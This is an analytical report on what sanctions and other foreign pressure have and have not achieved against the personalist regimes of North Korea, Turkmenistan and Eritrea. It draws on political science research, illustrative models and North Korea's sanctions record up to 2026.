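# What foreign pressure has and has not achieved against isolated one-man dictatorships: North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea

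## The three regimes and what counts as an external check

North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea are among the world's most closed dictatorships. In each, one man or one family decides who holds office and what the state does, outsiders can see little of the country, and the government presents it as self-sufficient. Foreign states have tried to influence all three, though with very different amounts of effort. They have variously banned exports, frozen bank accounts, broadcast news across the border, taken in refugees and threatened war, but all three regimes remain in power.

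How far can outsiders limit a ruler who depends on few people at home and trades little abroad? Foreign states can usually put pressure on a government because it needs customers, loans, spare parts and the goodwill of citizens who suffer when trade stops. If a government has few of those needs, it is not obvious what leverage remains. Advances in AI extend the question to future rulers, who could use AI-run weapons, surveillance and administration (automated force, for short) to manage with fewer soldiers, police and clerks than North Korea, Turkmenistan or Eritrea employs.

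### Personalist rule

Political scientists call a dictatorship a personalist regime when one leader, rather than a party or an officer corps, decides policy and who holds office. They usually cite a classification that the American political scientist Barbara Geddes proposed in 1999. She distinguished personalist rule from rule by a dominant party and rule by the military as an institution, and left out monarchies. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz added monarchies and some rarer forms, allowed for hybrids, and applied the scheme to 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010.

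A regime led by a general can be either military or personalist. It is military if other generals can overrule him and personalist if he can jail or kill his fellow officers, and the coders looked for that kind of evidence. Under this scheme, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, personalist regimes rose from 23 percent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 percent in 2010, when the data end. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) puts the current number at a few dozen, depending on the measure.

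Even a personalist ruler has essential supporters whose defection would bring him down. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call these supporters the winning coalition and the larger pool they come from the selectorate. Their theory holds that the smaller the coalition is relative to the pool, the less a ruler has to give each member to keep them loyal, because members are easier to replace. Geddes and colleagues agree that the coalition is central but doubt that knowing its size is enough. They ask whom its members represent and whether they can restrain the ruler. Ten generals with their own troops pose a different problem for a dictator than ten courtiers do, so a foreign government that hopes to turn somebody against him has to know which kind of supporter he depends on.

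North Korea is hard to classify because it has a large ruling party, the Korean Workers' Party. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, point out that Geddes's 1999 scheme classified it as a single-party regime and the 2014 data classified it as a hybrid of dominant-party and personalist rule. They go further and call it highly personalist. Their index combines ten questions, including whether high office depends on loyalty to the leader, whether the party's executive committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he personally controls the security apparatus. Once coders find an instance of one of these features, they count it for the rest of that leader's time in office, so the index records growth in personal power better than decline under the same leader.

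In their account, outsiders played a large part in this. The Soviet Union installed the regime, and China later backed it with troops. The Koreans who staffed the new army and party came from factions with different foreign ties and had never had to fight together to win power. They could not unite against Kim Il-sung, the founding leader, who curbed first the army and then the party within about a decade. Foreign states therefore helped remove the domestic limits on a North Korean ruler well before other foreign states tried to impose limits from outside.

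Turkmenistan and Eritrea fit the definition of a personalist regime more clearly. When Turkmenistan gained independence in 1991, its Communist first secretary, Saparmurat Niyazov, became president and the Communist Party became the Democratic Party, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that tracks democracy. The president appoints and dismisses senior officials at will. Turkmenistan had 104 deputy prime ministers in the 27 years to the end of 2018.

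In Eritrea the legislature has not met since 2010 and the government allows only one party, the People's Front for Democracy and Justice, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Eritrea* (2026). BTI, the Bertelsmann foundation's index of political and economic change, reports that army officers apply their own regulations in the regions they control while the civilian administration is powerless. Under Geddes's test, this is military rule only if the officers can restrain the president, Isaias Afwerki, and *Eritrea's Democratic Failure*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes him as governing by personal fiat. Insiders were also warned by the arrest in 2001 of eleven former senior officials from a group of critics known as the G-15, who have been missing ever since.

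### Pressure and its results

An external check is any action or threat by a foreign state, firm or organisation that limits what a ruler can do or how long he stays in power. Sanctions count, and so does a gas buyer who could stop paying or a neighbour who masses troops on the border. Bad harvests and palace quarrels do not count, however much damage they do.

An important difference among external checks is whether they need help from inside the country. Indirect pressure works only if people there change what they do, for example if officers turn on the ruler when their pay stops. Direct pressure acts on goods, territory or the ruler himself and needs no such cooperation, as when a navy seizes a cargo of missile parts or an army takes a province. A fuel embargo can apply both kinds of pressure. It grounds aircraft whatever the pilots think, and it may also persuade some of their commanders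 that the ruler has become a liability. The distinction matters most for automated force, which would remove a ruler's need for pilots but not his need for fuel.

To say that pressure "worked" is too vague to be of use, because governments apply it for such different ends. Five results are worth keeping apart:

1. Changed conduct abroad. The ruler withdraws troops, stops arming a rebel group or gives up a weapons programme that threatens others.
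2. A changed practice at home, such as an end to forced labour in the harvest or the release of prisoners.
3. Shrunken means of rule. The ruler keeps his policies but has less money, fuel or equipment with which to carry them out.
4. A replaced ruler, with the regime otherwise intact.
5. An ended regime.

The steps are ordered roughly by how much a ruler gives up, from the least to everything, but a country does not have to go through them in order. Turkmenistan changed presidents in 2022, and its human rights record has not improved since, according to Human Rights Watch's *Turkmenistan* page. Nobody abroad forced that handover, so it does not count as a result of foreign pressure.

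This report follows Geddes and colleagues in distinguishing a change of ruler from the end of a regime. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran, for example, has been continuously autocratic since 1925 but has had two regimes, the shahs' and the clerics'. Dictatorships outlast the fall of a dictator about half the time, but personalist ones usually do not. North Korea and Turkmenistan are unusual because each has changed rulers twice and kept its regime. Eritrea has never changed rulers, and according to a commentary in Geopolitical Monitor, its regime could crumble if Isaias died.

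Personalist rulers also have more to fear from losing office. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed after their ouster, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. They suggest that cutting aid might nudge a party or a junta towards giving up power, but that a personalist dictator would probably also need an offer of safe exile. A foreign state that demands such a ruler's departure is therefore asking for much more than one that demands a change of conduct, even if both use the same sanctions.

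Neither the end of sanctions nor a weak economy is enough to show that foreign pressure worked. *US lifts sanctions on Eritrea, with eye on Red Sea* (New Vision, 2026) reported that the United States lifted its measures in September 2026 to "advance US regional interests" on the Red Sea, which is little evidence of whether Eritrea had changed. From 1961 to 2010, according to Blattman and colleagues, personalist autocracies grew by an average of 1.37 percent a year, compared with 2.31 percent for autocracies with working institutions and 2.4 percent for democracies. These are raw averages, but the gap between the two kinds of autocracy largely held up when the economists controlled for earlier income. A weak economy under a personalist ruler may therefore simply result from how he rules. To show that sanctions had reduced his resources, we would need evidence that the economy changed course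 after they began.

### The three countries in late 2026

| | North Korea | Turkmenistan | Eritrea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Kim Jong Un, since 2011; grandson of the founder | Serdar Berdimuhamedow, president since 2022; his father and predecessor Gurbanguly keeps wide powers | Isaias Afwerki, since 1991 |
| Population | About 26 million | 6.3 million officially, probably far fewer | 3.8 to 6.4 million |
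| Yearly income per head | Roughly $1,200 | Roughly $8,000 at the official exchange rate, far less at the street rate | Roughly $400 to $650 |
| Main foreign money | Trade with China, arms and troops for Russia, stolen cryptocurrency | Natural gas, sold mostly to China | Mining, funds from Gulf states, money from emigrants |
| Active armed forces | About 1.3 million | Under 40,000 | Perhaps 150,000 to 300,000, mostly conscripts |
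| Foreign measures | UN sanctions since 2006, with further American, European and Asian ones | No broad sanctions; a US import ban on its cotton | UN sanctions lifted in 2018, the main US ones in September 2026 |

North Korea has nuclear weapons, the party organisation described above, and the heaviest sanctions of the three. It is also the oldest of the three, and Song and Wright count it as the longest-lasting non-monarchical dictatorship still in place. Greitens (2024) notes in *Why North Korea Survives* that the regime outlived the collapse of communism and the later waves of democratization.

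Turkmenistan's isolation is mostly self-imposed. No coalition of states has tried to cut it off. The government restricts visas for foreigners and travel by its own citizens, and its doctrine of permanent neutrality keeps it out of alliances. Human Rights Watch describes the country as closed to independent scrutiny. If outsiders have had little effect there, it may be partly because they have asked for little.

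Eritrea has twice been put under sanctions and then released from them. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo and other measures in 2009 and ended them in 2018. In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions over the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where Eritrean troops fought on the side of the Ethiopian government. Getachew (2026), in *US lifts sanctions targeting Eritrea's ruling party and the military*, reports that Washington has now dropped the sanctions on those two targets. Eritrea is therefore the only one of the three countries where years under sanctions can be compared with years after them.

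None of the three countries is self-reliant. China accounted for about 98 percent of the trade that North Korea's partners recorded with it in 2023. Turkmenistan sold China more than nine billion dollars' worth of gas that year, and the state depends on that income. United Nations agencies have long estimated that Eritrea's harvest covers only 60 to 70 percent of the food its people need, even after good rains. The rulers have limited their foreign ties to a small number, which might even make them more exposed to pressure if their main partner were willing to use its position.

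### How far to trust the figures

Almost every number above is an outsider's estimate. North Korea publishes no usable national accounts, so South Korea's central bank estimates the North's income from what it can learn about output, valued at South Korean prices. A South Korean trade agency adds up the trade that other countries' customs offices report. Smuggling and arms deals with Russia are largely missing from that total, so the 98 percent describes only legal, recorded trade. The troop numbers come mainly from Western military analysts and governments.

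Turkmenistan does publish economic figures, but they are misleading. International IDEA says the government has falsified economic data, partly to hide a long economic and food crisis. Independent media and analysts think unemployment could be as high as 60 percent. The fixed exchange rate also distorts the figures. A dollar has bought several times more manat on the black market than at the official rate, so converting incomes to dollars at the official rate overstates them.

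Even Eritrea's population is uncertain, because the country has held no census since independence. *World Report 2026; Eritrea*, by Human Rights Watch, estimates it at 3.8 million. Other sources give 6.4 million, including Civica's *Eritrea* profile, a compilation that draws on the archived CIA World Factbook. More than 660,000 Eritreans were living in exile at the end of 2024, equal to roughly 18 percent of the lower population estimate or about 10 percent of the higher one. Civica puts the economy at $2.5 billion, which is about $660 per person with the lower estimate and about $390 with the higher. The army makes up between 2 and 8 percent of the population, depending on which estimates of troop numbers and population are used.

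## How loss of money is supposed to bring a dictator down

Governments that impose sanctions on a dictatorship usually expect the ruler to lose the support of the people he pays. They block his exports or freeze his accounts to reduce his revenue. He would then pay his essential supporters less, some of them would abandon him, and he would resign or lose office in a coup. The pressure can also succeed without removing him. If he sees this coming, he may give the foreign governments what they want while he still has enough supporters to stay in power.

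Foreign states control only the first step in this chain, the loss of revenue. The rest depends on what the ruler, his officers and his officials decide to do. Pressure can also come from ordinary citizens, who may protest when prices rise and jobs disappear. In *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness*, Peksen (2016) set out both routes as the traditional case for sanctions. Using North Korea as the example, he argued that neither works well against an autocrat who has few supporters to look after and strong institutions for controlling everyone else.

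### Where the chain can break

Sanctions may cost the ruler little in the first place. According to Peksen, countries under sanctions lose about 3 percent of gross national product on average. In a review of the research, *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, von Soest (2023) rated the economic cost of a full trade embargo as high and that of travel bans and asset freezes on individuals as low. The loss is also limited when the countries imposing sanctions have few economic ties left to cut. The United States, Japan and South Korea had already ended or minimised theirs with North Korea.

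Other countries can also replace what the sanctions took away. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026, first published 2023) argue in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* that they are more likely to replace trade than aid. A company can profit from buying embargoed coal at a discount, but a government that takes over from a departing aid donor loses money, so it will step in only if it has a strong political reason. A ruler who relies on exports therefore has more ways around sanctions than one who relies on aid.

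If revenue does fall, the ruler still chooses who gets less. A dictator can look after a small elite while everyone else goes short, whereas a democratic government cannot compensate half the electorate for a lost export market. North Korea's leaders did this through the famine of the 1990s and successive rounds of sanctions. Peksen reports that senior officials kept desirable jobs and housing in Pyongyang, better food, and access to cars, jewellery and electronics. Some even profited from the sanctions, because the state let them join in smuggling through its trading companies.

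Supporters who do get less may stay loyal anyway. Even on a reduced income, an unhappy general may be much better off than if he resigned, fled or joined a plot. Many of North Korea's top officials belong to the extended Kim family. Others owe their posts partly to *songbun*, the state's ranking of citizens by family background and presumed loyalty. A new regime would have little reason to favour either group. This is one reason why, in von Soest's reading of the research, the composition of the winning coalition matters more than its size. Shortages can also strengthen a ruler's hold on his insiders, who lose more by falling out of favour if only the state can provide scarce goods.

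Officers who want a change still need others to act with them, and coup-proofing is meant to prevent that. Citizens face the same difficulty. Every North Korean belongs to an *inminban*, a neighbourhood unit whose members must watch and report on one another, so people who share a grievance cannot safely find each other. Even a successful coup might replace only the ruler and leave the regime and its foreign policy in place.

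The ruler might still concede before any of this happens, depending on what the foreign governments demand. Most personalist rulers end up in exile, in prison or dead after losing office, so they have good reason to refuse any concession that would make an overthrow easier. A ruler may tolerate withdrawing troops from a neighbouring country, but releasing political prisoners or allowing an opposition party could be more dangerous to the ruler than the sanctions are.

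### How much money a ruler can lose

A short calculation shows how these steps fit together. Its formula and numbers are illustrations made for this report and do not describe any real country.

Suppose a ruler has yearly revenue R. He has N essential supporters, each of whom must receive an amount d to stay loyal, and he has fixed running costs F for his army, police and administration. If sanctions take away a share s of his revenue, he has R(1 − s) left. He can pay everyone as long as

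R(1 − s) ≥ Nd + F.

The largest share he can lose, his breaking point, is therefore

s* = 1 − (Nd + F)/R.

With R = 100, N = 30, d = 2 and F = 20, the supporters cost 60 and the running costs bring the total to 80. The breaking point is 1 − 80/100, or 20 percent. A larger cut leaves the ruler without enough money to pay all his supporters and forces.

Before the sanctions he has 20 left over each year, which he can spend on palaces or missiles. A cut of 15 percent takes most of that money without putting him in danger. It shrinks his means of rule, the third result on the outcome scale. Sanctions can therefore be worth imposing even if nobody expects them to bring the ruler down. Peksen similarly argues that North Korea's leadership is unlikely to give up its nuclear programme, because it regards the weapons as a guarantee of survival, but that restrictions on nuclear technology might still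 slow the programme down.

Foreign states can usually reach only part of a ruler's revenue. If 40 of the 100 come from abroad, they have to cut off half of that income to reach the breaking point. If a patron then replaces 10 of the loss, they have to cut off three quarters. If only 15 come from abroad, even a total embargo falls short, unless the domestic economy depends on imports that the embargo also stops. A ruler whose country earns little abroad may therefore be hard to bring down this way, even if the country is poor.

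The formula also treats d as fixed, but in practice it changes. Insiders who realise that the ruler is in trouble can demand more. If each supporter demands 2.5 instead of 2, the bill rises to 95 and the breaking point drops from 20 percent to 5 percent, although the sanctions are no tougher. Sanctions can also lower d, because an official who can no longer travel or keep money abroad has fewer places to go and might settle for 1.5. The breaking point would then be 35 percent. Outsiders cannot reliably predict which will happen.

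This account also leaves out fear and ideology. Some supporters would stay for very little money because they believe in the cause or expect to be shot if they leave, and a foreign threat may make them back the ruler more strongly. A ruler can also reward people with things other than money, such as housing or permission to smuggle. If he has savings of 30, he can cover a yearly shortfall of 10 for three years, by which time the foreign coalition may have lost interest. And if he responds to discontent with more policing, his costs rise just as his revenue falls.

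### What sanctions on insiders do to trust

Western governments have increasingly targeted insiders with travel bans and asset freezes on named people. Von Soest dates this trend to the early 2000s, after the UN embargo on Iraq had done terrible harm to civilians in the 1990s. Freezing a general's bank account barely affects the state's revenue, but it makes his job less attractive, and governments hope he will turn against the ruler to get his name off the list.

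Game theorists have examined how a ruler might respond. He needs officials powerful enough to put down unrest, but they may also be powerful enough to overthrow him, and he cannot be sure who is loyal.

In this example, again with invented numbers, a ruler has one senior official. If the official is an opportunist, he values serving a regime that survives at 10, leaving at 3 and seizing power at 20. If he holds a share x of the power that the ruler could give him, a coup succeeds with probability x. If he serves, the regime survives unrest with probability 0.5 + 0.5x. He serves only if 10(0.5 + 0.5x) is at least 20x, so the ruler can safely give him up to a third of that power. At a third, the regime has a 67 percent chance of surviving unrest.

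If sanctions take 4 from the value of serving, the opportunist will serve only as long as 6(0.5 + 0.5x) is at least 20x. That limits his share of power to about 18 percent, and the regime's chance of surviving unrest falls to 59 percent. The ruler could gamble and give the official all the power. A true loyalist would keep him safe and an opportunist would certainly remove him, so his chance of survival would equal the probability that the official is loyal. A ruler who puts that probability at 40 percent will keep the official weak, but one who puts it at 62 percent does better by giving him everything, which he would not have done without the sanctions.

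Sanctions reduce both rulers' chances of survival, exposing the distrustful ruler to an uprising and the trusting ruler to a coup. Once an opportunistic official's loss from sanctions exceeds about 4.8, he will leave or plot regardless of his share of power, so harsher sanctions make no further difference.

Eritrea and Venezuela roughly fit these two patterns. Many of Eritrea's senior officials share a history in the independence war and have a reputation for loyalty. No mass uprising challenged Isaias while UN sanctions were in force, but in January 2013 he survived a coup attempt that senior officers supported. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro distrusted his commanders and replaced them often. Under sanctions he faced large protests and some prominent defections, but his insiders did not overthrow him, and American forces captured him in January 2026. Sanctions were only one of many influences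 in either country. The Eritrean leadership is so secretive that outsiders can only guess how much power Isaias shares with his generals.

### What the cross-national studies found

*Dealing with Tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) provides the most direct test of whether sanctions unseat dictators. It combines sanctions records with data on authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 1997 and uses survival models, which estimate a ruler's risk of losing office at a given time if he has lasted until then.

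Foreign governments may prefer to sanction rulers who already look weak. A simple comparison would then overstate the effect of sanctions by counting rulers who were about to fall anyway. Escribà-Folch and Wright therefore used a selection correction, which estimates how likely each ruler was to face sanctions and takes that into account when estimating the effect of sanctions.

One study found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to leave office, both by regular means and by irregular means such as a coup. In single-party and military regimes, sanctions had little effect on whether the leader stayed.

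Their explanation is that personalist rulers and monarchs pay for patronage with foreign aid and taxes on trade, which outsiders can interrupt. Single-party and military regimes can more easily raise other taxes and spend more on rewards and repression. Under pressure, personalist rulers tended to cut productive public spending, such as spending on public jobs and capital goods. So the typical personalist ruler under sanctions protects payments to his supporters for as long as he can and lets the rest of the state decay.

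Escribà-Folch and Wright extended this work in a 2015 book, *Foreign Pressure and the Politics of Autocratic Survival*. Budra, who reviewed it for the London School of Economics, reports that they again found sanctions most effective against personalist regimes. But they noted that a ruler who can no longer afford patronage has to rely more on repression, and they found that sanctions, aid conditions and human rights campaigns have limited effects. According to Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, the book also found that oil revenue makes dictatorships of every type, including personalist ones, resilient to sanctions.

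Licht's *Hazards or Hassles* (2015) found that sanctions had a considerably smaller effect on leaders' hold on power than earlier studies had suggested. It used better data on how leaders lose power and allowed for the possibility that leaders who face sanctions, or threats of them, were less secure to begin with. On this evidence, sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. That does not rule out the ranking in the 2010 paper, because personalist rulers could be the most vulnerable group and still be fairly safe.

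Other researchers have asked whether the target gives in, rather than whether the ruler falls. Peksen (2019), in *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, found that personalist regimes conceded about as often as democracies, while single-party and military regimes conceded less often. Peksen argues that personalist rulers lack the institutional capacity to withstand the costs.

Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti built a newer dataset of 309 episodes between 1990 and 2018. They defined an episode as one sender's measures against one target over the same violation, so American and European sanctions on a country count separately. They put aid suspensions in a separate category. Single-party regimes and monarchies were the most resistant. They also found that wealthy targets resisted economic sanctions better than poor ones, but that wealth gave no such advantage when donors suspended aid. This fits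 their argument that donors are hard to replace.

| Study | Years | What counts as an effect | Personalist regimes | Single-party regimes | Military regimes | Monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escribà-Folch and Wright | 1960–1997 | The ruler loses office | More vulnerable | Little effect | Little effect | Vulnerable, in their argument |
| Peksen | Up to 2005 | The target concedes | About like democracies | More resistant | More resistant | Not reported separately |
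| Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti | 1990–2018 | The target concedes at least in part | More vulnerable | More resistant | Not among the most resistant | More resistant |

The three studies agree about personalist and single-party regimes even though they cover different periods and measure different things. They disagree about monarchies. Escribà-Folch and Wright argued that a king who depends on outside money might be easy to destabilise. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti favour the explanation that a royal family with settled rules of succession is also an institution.

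However, the newer evidence on monarchies is thin. Only about six of the 309 episodes involve them, including two in Qatar and one each in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Nepal. Most of these are rich Gulf states. Several poorer or less secure monarchies, such as those of Ethiopia and Afghanistan, fell in the 1970s, before the data begin in 1990. The disagreement may therefore be due as much to which monarchies were left by then as to the effects of monarchy itself.

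Success rates depend heavily on what researchers count as success. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues credited sanctions with achieving their aims in about a third of cases, while Robert Pape put the figure at 5 percent, as von Soest recounts. Pape required the target to give in completely and did not credit sanctions if military force accompanied them. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti chose a looser standard. They recorded progress when the target met at least part of the demands, and they did not assume that sanctions alone were responsible.

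The effects of sanctions are often impossible to separate from those of whatever else foreign governments were doing. Idi Amin lost power in Uganda in 1979, within months of an American trade embargo, but a Tanzanian invasion drove him out. In *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?*, Peksen (2019) criticises researchers for studying sanctions apart from the diplomacy and incentives that usually come with them. Peksen also notes that most databases are static, which makes it hard to study how timing affects the result. This is a serious limitation for a country like North Korea, where sanctions have lasted for decades and changed many times.

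### Why these three regimes have lasted

Even if personalist rulers are easier targets, sanctions only raise their risk of losing office, which partly explains why the regimes in North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea are all still in power. Doubling that risk would be a large effect by the standards of this research. But if sanctions raised a ruler's chance of losing office from 5 to 10 percent a year, about 35 of every 100 such rulers would still be in office ten years later, compared with 60 without sanctions. These three regimes are also among the longest-lasting of dozens of personalist regimes, so choosing them means choosing cases in which pressure did not remove the regime.

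The three countries also have little weight in the statistics. Turkmenistan and Eritrea became independent only in the last years of the 1960–1997 data. North Korea and Eritrea each account for four of the 309 episodes and Turkmenistan for one, about 3 percent in total. The averages therefore mostly describe rulers who had more foreign ties to lose.

North Korea may not be an easy target for sanctions. It counts as both a personalist and a single-party regime in the data that Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti used, and single-party regimes resist sanctions best.

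A party that no longer restrains its leader can still control careers, distribute housing and keep watch on neighbourhoods, and these functions help a regime get through a shortage. This explanation works less well for Turkmenistan and Eritrea, which are more clearly personalist, although Eritrea's ruling party has close ties to the army.

The finding about oil probably applies to Turkmenistan's gas too, since revenue from both goes straight to the state and takes few workers to produce. But no coalition has ever tried to cut off Turkmenistan's gas revenue, so the government's survival is almost no evidence of whether that revenue would protect it. North Korea and Eritrea have no comparable oil or gas income. Eritrea's mines bring in foreign money in a similar way, but the statistical result concerns oil and may not apply to gold or copper.

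Cutting off aid or trade hurts a government only if it has some to lose. The governments most hostile to North Korea have almost no trade with it, which removes their leverage, but the country still relies on China for nearly all its recorded trade. UN sanctions on Eritrea concentrated on arms and on individuals' travel and assets, and left most ordinary trade alone. The formula suggests that such measures would fall well short of the loss needed to bring down the government, whatever its institutions were like. The government's survival is therefore weak evidence that it could withstand a serious loss of revenue.

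**Patrons.** Support from a patron best explains why loss of money has not brought down North Korea's dictatorship. A patron can replace lost revenue, and its help in keeping an army loyal may matter as much, as the political scientist Adam Casey found for clients of the Soviet Union. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's argument about aid allows for this exception, since a government with a strong political motive will pay to replace a donor.

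China has such a motive because it trades with North Korea and values the country as a buffer between itself and the American troops in South Korea. Peksen therefore expected China to support sanctions that might slow the nuclear programme and to oppose any that threatened the regime's survival. If that is right, China has the strongest reason not to push North Korea past its breaking point, though it is the only state that could.

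## Cutting off trade and money: North Korea and its patrons

The heaviest economic blow North Korea has suffered since the Korean War came when its patron, the Soviet Union, stopped subsidising its trade, though nobody intended this as a sanction. For decades Moscow had supplied oil, machinery and weapons at low prices, often on loans that North Korea never repaid. In September 1990 Moscow recognised South Korea, and from 1991 it wanted payment in hard currency at world prices, which North Korea could rarely manage. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their level in the late 1980s. North Korea's recorded trade with all countries fell from roughly $4.2 billion in 1990 to $2.6 billion in 1991 and $1.4 billion in 1998.

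### The end of Soviet support and the famine

The loss of cheap oil hurt the whole economy. Farms depended on chemical fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps, and mines needed power to keep water out. With less fuel and fewer spare parts, the country mined less coal and generated less electricity, so it made less fertiliser and harvested less food. China covered part of the shortfall at first but cut its grain exports in 1994. Floods in 1995 and 1996 then ruined much of the harvest. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30 percent in all.

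Researchers at the bank later estimated the country's stock of factories, machines and buildings. According to The Asia Business Daily, they found that it grew quickly until 1989, fell sharply in the 1990s and was 24 percent above its 1989 level by 2018. It was then worth 3.9 times a year's output, compared with about 3 times in advanced countries. In a country this poor, such a high ratio probably means that many factories stand idle because they lack power and parts.

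The state ration system, on which most townspeople relied, stopped delivering regular food in much of the country. Estimates of the deaths range from about 220,000, the figure North Korean officials gave, to 3.5 million, the figure from Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist charity. The charity had interviewed refugees, most of them from the worst-hit provinces, and projected their losses onto the whole country. Demographers using population data reached much lower totals than the charity did. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated 600,000 to 1 million deaths. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek, who could also use the 2008 census, estimated 240,000 to 420,000. Even the lowest of these figures is about 1 percent of the population.

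The regime survived both the famine and the July 1994 death of its founder, Kim Il-sung. It looked after its elite, while many other families lived off private markets, which officials tolerated because they could no longer feed everyone. Aid from hostile governments also helped the regime survive. The United States gave about $1.3 billion in food, fuel oil and other aid between 1995 and 2008, and South Korea gave more. Donors wanted to save lives, and some also feared what a collapse would bring.

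North Korea's regime can therefore survive a loss as large as the one it took in the 1990s, at least when emergency aid is available. Nobody outside the country knows how far state revenue fell, but it probably fell further than output, since state factories suffered most and the new markets at first paid little tax. To bring the regime down, sanctions would have to do more damage than that, or come when it had fewer ways to adjust.

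### What the Security Council banned

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 it had adopted ten sanctions resolutions in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The team consists of eleven countries that have monitored the sanctions since 2024.

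| Adopted | What North Korea had done | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods; ban on selling it luxuries; asset freezes and travel bans on listed people |
| June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on all its arms exports and nearly all arms imports; a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
| January and March 2013 | Satellite launch; third nuclear test | More names on the list; limits on banking and bulk cash; compulsory inspection of suspect cargo |
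| March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; bans on exports of gold and rare earths, and of coal and iron with a large exemption |
| November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Cap on coal exports of about $400 million a year; bans on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| June 2017 | Missile launches | More names on the list |
| August 2017 | First intercontinental missile tests | Full bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood; freeze on the number of workers abroad |
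| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; first caps on oil imports |
| December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Annual caps of 500,000 barrels of refined oil and 4 million barrels of crude; ban on importing machinery, vehicles and metals; return of workers within two years |

For ten years these sanctions dealt mainly with weapons, luxuries and named people, and left most of North Korea's income alone. They were expanded from 2016, and by the end of 2017 they banned about nine tenths of the country's previous exports. China bought nearly all of these goods, so the bans depended on Chinese customs officers, who enforced them. North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $1.8 billion in 2017 and roughly $240 million in 2018.

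Imports fell much less, to about $2.6 billion in 2018, more than ten times the country's official exports. North Korea must have paid for the difference out of savings or with money that customs records do not show.

China and Russia would not go as far on oil. In September 2017 the United States proposed a full oil embargo, which would have been direct pressure of the strongest kind, but dropped it to win their votes. The final cap on refined products was almost 90 percent below earlier supplies, but the cap on crude let China keep sending about as much as before through its pipeline.

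The Bank of Korea estimates that North Korea's output fell by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018. Drought contributed to the 2017 fall, but the size and timing of the drop in exports make sanctions the most likely main cause overall. This is the clearest case of UN pressure reducing the resources the regime uses to rule, though the decline was much milder than that of the 1990s. When the government closed its borders against COVID-19 in 2020, it cut trade further than the Security Council had, to about $700 million in 2021.

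In 2006 the Council said its aim was for North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles completely. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between then and the end of 2017. By the time the Council banned coal exports outright, North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests and launched missiles with intercontinental range, so the bans on its exports came too late to keep it from developing either weapon. They may have limited how many it could build, but nobody can say how large the arsenal would be without them.

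In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimated North Korea's nuclear arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and described "very serious" advances, including a probable new uranium enrichment plant, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Some foreign technology has also reached North Korea despite the ban. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines weapons on battlefields, found recently made foreign components in North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. One of the missiles appeared to date from 2024.

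### What Kim asked for in Hanoi

In February 2019 Kim Jong Un met US President Donald Trump in Hanoi and offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon, North Korea's main known nuclear site. His foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said that in return Kim wanted the UN to lift the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that affected the civilian economy. American officials said this amounted to nearly all the sanctions that mattered. They wanted North Korea to give up more than Yongbyon, and the summit ended without an agreement.

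Kim's request is good evidence that the later rounds hurt. He asked for relief from the bans that had just wiped out his exports, but not from the arms embargo or the earlier measures. But Ri said that a security guarantee mattered more to North Korea, and that it had asked for sanctions relief because it expected the United States to find military concessions harder.

The offer gives a rough idea of what Kim would give up for sanctions relief. If he meant it, he would have given up Yongbyon, which took decades of work to build. He would not include his other nuclear sites or his existing warheads, and he went home with the sanctions in place. The pressure was strong enough to make him offer a trade, but far too weak to make him disarm. In the following years Russia and cryptocurrency theft gave him other ways to get money, so he would presumably demand more in return now.

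### How North Korea made up the loss

Trade with China has partly recovered. It totaled about $2.5 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to figures from the Japanese broadcaster NHK cited in EconoTimes' *North Korea's economy grows 3.5% for third year of expansion*. At that pace, the year's total would be about $3 billion, roughly half the 2016 level. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea’s trade with China slumps despite new bridge opening*, reported $254 million for October, down from nearly $300 million in September. This year foreign visitors filmed what looked like Chinese-made vehicles outside Pyongyang's main station, although UN sanctions generally prohibit selling cars to North Korea.

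The war in Ukraine gave North Korea a second patron, Russia. North Korea began sending it ammunition in September 2023 and had shipped more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods by the spring of 2025, according to one of the governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In 2024, North Korea supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 200 military vehicles.

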